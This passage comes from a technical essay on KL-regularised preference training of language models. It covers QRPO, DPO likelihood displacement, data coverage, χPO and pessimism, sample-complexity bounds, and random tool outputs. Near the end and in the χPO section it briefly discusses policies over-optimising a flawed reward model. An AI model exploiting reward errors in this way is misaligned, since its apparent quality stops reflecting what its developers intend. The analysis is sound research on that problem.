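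If ties instead count as half a win, as Balashankar and colleagues count them, the calibrated reward is 1 − p/2 for a correct response and (1 − p)/2 for a failure. These always differ by one half, so the optimal policy is the same as for the original 0/1 reward with β doubled. Best-of-N gives another result, since it succeeds whenever at least one of the N attempts is correct.

| Pass rate before | Quantile, β = 0.1 | Ties count half, β = 0.1 | Best-of-11 | Original 0/1 reward, β = 0.1 |
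|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 60% | 10.5% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 69% | above 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 99.3% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

When rewards are tied, the log-quantile alone no longer reproduces best-of-N. Sessa and colleagues derive a correction factor, which lies between 1 and N, but they leave it out of their algorithm because it had little effect in their experiments. With an initial pass rate of 1%, leaving it out would reduce the target's pass rate from 10.5% to 1.1%.

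All the versions in the table that use a regression target need an estimate of the pass rate. The same estimate directly gives the partition function of the original 0/1 reward, so the quantile offers no advantage in computing this constant.

For rewards between pass/fail and continuous, the size of the ties, especially at the top score, predicts the uniform formula's error better than the number of possible values does. Matrenok and colleagues scored programs by the share of tests passed, partly to make the reward nearly continuous. If 30% of the reference policy's programs on an easy problem pass every test and the rest are spread evenly over lower scores, the correct constant at β = 0.1 is 0.88, and the uniform formula makes every implied probability about three times too large. If instead 70% fail every test and the rest are spread evenly over higher scores, the correct constant is 0.80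 and the implied probabilities are only 1.3 times too large.

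## Does a known partition function make offline data sufficient?

If a developer knows β log Z(x) exactly, the squared loss has the right target for every response in the dataset, but it has no term for any other response. When training lowers the total probability of the responses in the dataset, other responses must become more probable, and the loss does not depend on which ones do.

### Where the remaining probability goes

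We can see this by splitting response A of the three-response example into two responses, A and D. Both have a reward of 0, so Z is unchanged, and V* is 0.70 at β = 0.1. Suppose the dataset contains only A and B. Their targets, r − V*, are −0.70 and −0.20, so both should become less likely. The last column shows the result of training a policy with one adjustable logit per response, using the exact constant and small steps from the reference.

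| Response | In the data | Reward | Reference | Optimal policy | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | 0.60 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| B | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| C | no | 1 | 0.05 | 0.967 | 0.013 |
| D | no | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.954 |

The loss is zero, but the mean reward has fallen from 0.175 to 0.03. Lowering the probabilities of A and B raises the logit of each unseen response in proportion to its current probability. D starts out twice as likely as C, so its logit rises faster and it ends up with nearly all the probability.

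With real text, almost all the probability is on unseen responses even before fine-tuning. If a model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.7, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³¹, so making it ten times as likely directly shifts almost no probability. Offline training works only because changing the parameters to fit some responses also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

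*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this generalisation helps. Three responses start with equal probability, and the best one never appears in the data. Each logit is a weighted sum of two features, and the middle response's features are the average of the other two's. Training the model to prefer the middle response to the worst one therefore also raises the probability of the best one. When the middle response is e times as likely as the worst, the probabilities are 67% for the best, 24% for the middle and 9% for the worst. The model has improved even though both training responses have become less likely, because the probability they lost went to the best response.

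### Likelihood displacement in DPO

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the preference loss decreases. It calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. The analysis covers losses that depend only on the difference between two log-probabilities, including those of DPO, IPO and REBEL.

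To rule out complicated causes, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt whose two responses were one token each. The probability of the preferred token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every setting they report. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the tokens that gained probability were harmless variants such as "yes". Training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most.

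This happens because of how a model computes logits. Each token's logit is the inner product of a vector representing the text so far and a vector for the token. A DPO step moves the text vector towards the preferred token's vector and away from the other token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise the logit of a token with the opposite meaning.

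The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate on one benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then scored each training pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

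### Do fixed targets prevent the drift?

Matrenok and colleagues cite this work as a reason to prefer QRPO. They argue that a relative loss can keep lowering the probabilities of both responses, whereas regression on single responses has fixed targets that move probability towards responses with higher rewards and away from unfamiliar text.

Fixed targets limit how much probability leaves the training responses, but they don't control where it goes. A response with a positive target can't lose probability without increasing its own loss, and the downward push on a response with a negative target stops at a certain level. But in the four-response example the targets were fixed and exact, and the probability still went to D.

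The limit also weakens as β shrinks. As described earlier, preferred and rejected responses separated at β = 0.1 in QRPO's training, while both became less likely for β of 0.01 or below. When the training data came from the reference policy, the average probability fell at every β that Matrenok and colleagues tried, from 0.0001 to 0.1. They got their best chat results at β = 0.0003. At that value, the average target log-ratio for preferred responses, whose mean quantile was 0.91, is

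(0.91 − 1)/0.0003 − log 0.0003 ≈ −292

Training is unlikely to reduce a good response's probability by a factor of e²⁹², so the loss mostly keeps lowering that probability without reaching its target.

Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix. They found that aggressive training at small β still improves the model at first. Lowering the probability of poor responses more than that of good ones tends, through generalisation, to raise the probability of even better ones. But the loss does not control which responses gain probability. In their runs the model improved quickly and later degraded sharply, which they attribute to the accumulation of these uncontrolled updates. They consider small β unsuitable for training a model on many tasks, because damage outside the tested task may go unnoticed, and recommend a larger β with several rounds of fresh samples. In their chat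 tests QRPO often beat DPO and REBEL, but its scores come partly from settings in which fixed targets offer the least protection.

### What the data must cover

Coverage theory is about which responses a data source must be able to produce for training to find a good policy. The strongest condition, global coverage, is that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the data source does. A policy could give any single response probability 1, so the source must produce every possible response with probability at least 1/C. For a language model, C would be astronomically large.

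Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs this condition when the data come from the reference policy. Their proof assumes that the reward implied by the policy is accurate on average over the data, with no unknown offset for each prompt. This means the constant is assumed to be correct, so the result also applies to regression on single responses. Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference policy produces only two of them. If the trained policy's implied reward is 0.01 too low for each of those two, then at β = 0.1 the third response receives 9.5% of the probability. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is −∞. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty would be large instead of infinite.

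Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs less coverage because it measures the KL penalty on responses from the current policy. If the policy starts to write text that the reference policy would rarely write, that text appears in its samples and the penalty rises. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. The data then only need to cover policies within that limit, but this can still be demanding. With R = 1 and β = 0.1 the limit is 20, which would allow a policy to always write a response that the reference policy produces once in 485 million attempts.

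Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds this penalty to DPO. It trains on offline preference pairs, but also samples responses from the current policy and penalises their log-ratios. These samples need no labels or scores, but HyPO has to generate them during training, which DPO avoids. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49, compared with 69 for DPO.

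Unscored samples can fix only part of the problem. In the four-response example, of the policies that meet both targets, the one closest to the reference divides the remaining probability between C and D in their original ratio of 1 to 2. C then gets 32%, far better than 1.3%, but reaching 97% requires either a score for C or a model that generalises correctly.

### A penalty that reflects uncertainty

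*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak for offline data. Suppose a policy writes a response 10% of the time and the reference policy writes it once in a million samples. This response adds about 1.15 to the KL divergence, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.115 in units of reward. But a dataset of 10,000 reference samples would almost certainly not contain the response, so the data would provide no direct evidence about its quality.

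They measure coverage by C, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses, which equals 1 plus the χ² divergence. The response above adds 10,000 to C. With n samples from the reference policy, the error in estimating another policy's reward grows roughly as √(C/n), so here it would be about as large as the full range from 0 to 1. A penalty on the χ² divergence therefore discourages a policy from relying on responses that the data cover poorly. In reinforcement learning, lowering the estimated value of poorly covered choices is called pessimism.

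Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO. With ρ for π/π_ref, it replaces log ρ in the loss with ρ + log ρ. The optimal policy then satisfies

r(x,y) − λ(x) = β( ρ + log ρ )

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the equation that described the mean-reward loss, with κ fixed at 1. Compared with a response whose probability stays the same, a response that scores 1 point higher can become about 8.8 times as likely at β = 0.1. With KL alone, the factor is 22,026.

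Comparing two responses cancels λ(x), just as it cancels β log Z(x). A version for single responses would need λ(x), and knowing Z(x) wouldn't supply it. With quantile rewards, λ would again be the same for every prompt, and a developer could find it numerically.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. This condition is called single-policy concentrability. The guarantee also means that the trained policy is never much worse than the reference. Adding a supervised loss to DPO does not give the same guarantee for general policy classes. Huang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation, where a model's true quality falls as training continues, comes partly from flaws in current algorithms, not only from missing data. But the guarantee doesn't help a developer find an excellent response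 that the dataset barely covers.

### How much data the KL penalty saves

The KL penalty can reduce the number of samples needed to come close to π*, although it doesn't prevent over-optimisation. By the identity in the first section, a policy π falls short of the best objective value by β KL(π‖π*). If the errors in the estimated rewards have a small standard deviation δ across responses, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of about δ²/(2β²) from π*, so the shortfall is about δ²/(2β). With n samples, δ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the shortfall. Without a penalty, the best policy always chooses the highest-scoring response, and an error of δ can cause a shortfall of δ. That shortfall shrinks only like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much under the penalty.

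*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) studies this in the simplest setting, where a policy makes one choice from a finite list, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reference policy generated the data. According to Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, the number of samples needed for a shortfall of at most ε is, apart from constants and logarithms,

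K·C / ( ε·max(ε, β) )

where K is the number of choices and C is the largest value of π*/π_ref. When ε is smaller than β, this grows like 1/ε. When the penalty is weak compared with the accuracy required, it returns to the usual 1/ε².

This result depends on the partition function through C, since the largest value of π*/π_ref is exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). For rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 0.1, this ratio can approach 22,026 when excellent responses are extremely rare. With quantile rewards at the same β, it is at most about 10, so data sampled from π_ref always cover QRPO's optimal policy fairly well. Data from another source don't have this guarantee.

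The factor K makes the formula unusable for language models if every possible text counts as a separate choice. Results with function approximation replace K with a measure of how complex the set of possible reward functions is. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove 1/ε rates both for finite lists and with function approximation in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. Their penalty is KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. They find that the rate returns to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak.

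Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, extend the 1/ε rate to tasks with several steps and finitely many situations and actions. Their method estimates the value of each action from recorded trajectories. Without pessimism, their upper bound on the number of samples contains a factor exp(H(H+1)/β), where H is the number of steps and each step's reward is at most 1. For ten steps at β = 1, this factor is about 6 × 10⁴⁷. Pessimism removes it from the bound. Because these are upper bounds, they don't prove that the version without pessimism needs that much data.

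Hao and colleagues allow data from any source that covers everything the optimal policy π* does. Since π* gives some probability to every action that the reference policy π_ref can take, the source must also give some probability to each of those actions in the situations that π* reaches. Data from π_ref meet this condition automatically, but data from a stronger model may not, even if its responses are very good.

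### Random tool outputs

So far, the policy's choices have determined the whole response. An agent that searches the web or talks to a user also receives text that it doesn't generate. If that text is random, the identity between reward and log-ratio fails for single trajectories, even with an exact constant.

A version of the identity still holds at each step. Let s be everything written so far and a the next token or action. As Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, explain, the optimal policy satisfies

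β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

where V*(s) is the highest regularised reward attainable from s onwards, and Q*(s,a) is the same quantity after taking action a. In ordinary text generation, adding a token leads to exactly one new state s′, so Q*(s,a) = V*(s′). Adding the equations for all the steps cancels the values in between and leaves r − V*(x), which is the identity used throughout.

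If the next state is random, Q*(s,a) is an average of V*(s′) over the possible outcomes. The intermediate values no longer cancel, and the sum becomes

β log( π* / π_ref ) = r − V*(x) + Ξ

Here Ξ is the sum over steps of the expected next value minus the actual next value, so it is negative when the agent has been lucky. It averages to zero over the randomness of the environment but is usually nonzero on any one trajectory.

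For example, suppose an agent can answer from memory, which always earns 0.3, or run a search, which earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The reference policy chooses each option half of the time, and β is 0.25. V* is then 0.42, and the probability of searching should rise from 50% to 69%. The correct target for searching is 0.08 whatever the search returns, but r − V* is 0.58 when the search earns 1 and −0.42 when it earns 0.

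Randomness also changes the constant. Averaging exp(r/β) over the reference policy's trajectories gives 0.69 instead of 0.42, because it treats a lucky search result as something the agent could learn to choose. QRPO's constant has the same problem. If rewards depended only on luck, no policy could improve on an average quantile of 0.5, but the formula would still give 0.77 at β = 0.1, so every action would have a negative target on average.

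With the correct V*, the errors in the search example average out over many trajectories. They may not average out if the agent acts again after reading a tool's output, because earlier luck then becomes part of the target for later actions. The effect of that luck works like a baseline and cancels out of the expected gradient if the trajectories come from the current policy, but it generally doesn't cancel if they are offline.

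Zhang avoids the problem by fitting each token separately. The target for a token depends on how much it improves the expected final reward under the policy that generated the data. The constant at that step is β times a KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which software can compute directly. Zhang shows that the gradients remain correct when tool outputs are random, and that computing them requires only the final reward of each trajectory. The method requires complete trajectories from a known policy with recorded probabilities, so it suits data from an older copy of the model better than a dataset of unknown origin.

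Liu instead studies what a fixed dataset can support when the environment's dynamics are unknown. The method, pessimistic soft value iteration, estimates the reward and possible next states for each action rather than fitting whole trajectories. It subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarely observed actions, then calculates the values and the policy from these estimates. It therefore averages over random outcomes before computing any log-ratio.

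One of Liu's examples shows why the penalty can matter. A common action succeeds three quarters of the time, and a large number of rare actions succeed half of the time. The dataset contains each rare action about once, and many of them therefore have an observed success rate of 100%. At small β, a method that treats these observed rates as the true ones gives at least half of its probability to such actions, while the pessimistic method does not.

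Random environments also make coverage harder to guarantee. When outcomes are deterministic and the task has H steps, π* makes no trajectory more than exp(H/β) times as likely as π_ref does. With random outcomes, there may be no such limit. Liu proves a weaker guarantee, in which H is the average length of a trajectory. An event that happens with probability p under π* has a probability under π_ref of at least

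exp(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β)

At β = 6H, an event that π* reaches 1% of the time would occur at least once in about 16,000 reference trajectories. This is enough to learn from reference data without further assumptions about coverage, although the number of samples needed can grow faster than 1/ε.

For data that cover π* well, Liu finds that the required number of samples is the one-step formula multiplied by H³, where K is now the number of combinations of situation and action. The method achieves this rate when β is at least 1.4H. Total rewards are typically at most about H, so this corresponds to β = 1.4 on a scale where the best total is 1. At that β, π* can make no action more than about twice as likely as π_ref does, and developers usually want much larger changes. For smaller β, Liu's general guarantee contains H⁴. The constants are also so large that, at the sample sizes Liu simulated,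 the guaranteed performance is worse than that of the reference policy. In those simulations the method without a penalty did better than the pessimistic one, so the case for pessimism depends on having many rarely observed actions.

### Errors in the reward model

Knowing Z(x) doesn't make the reward correct. The policy can still over-optimise the reward once it produces text unlike the reward model's training data. At β = 0.1, overestimating one response's reward by 0.3 makes its target probability about 20 times too high relative to the others. The partition function computed from the same reward model includes this error, so the policy is correctly normalised but optimal for the wrong reward.

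New labels on the policy's own responses can correct such errors because they add information about the text it now generates. HyPO's samples are unscored, so they can only keep the policy closer to the reference.
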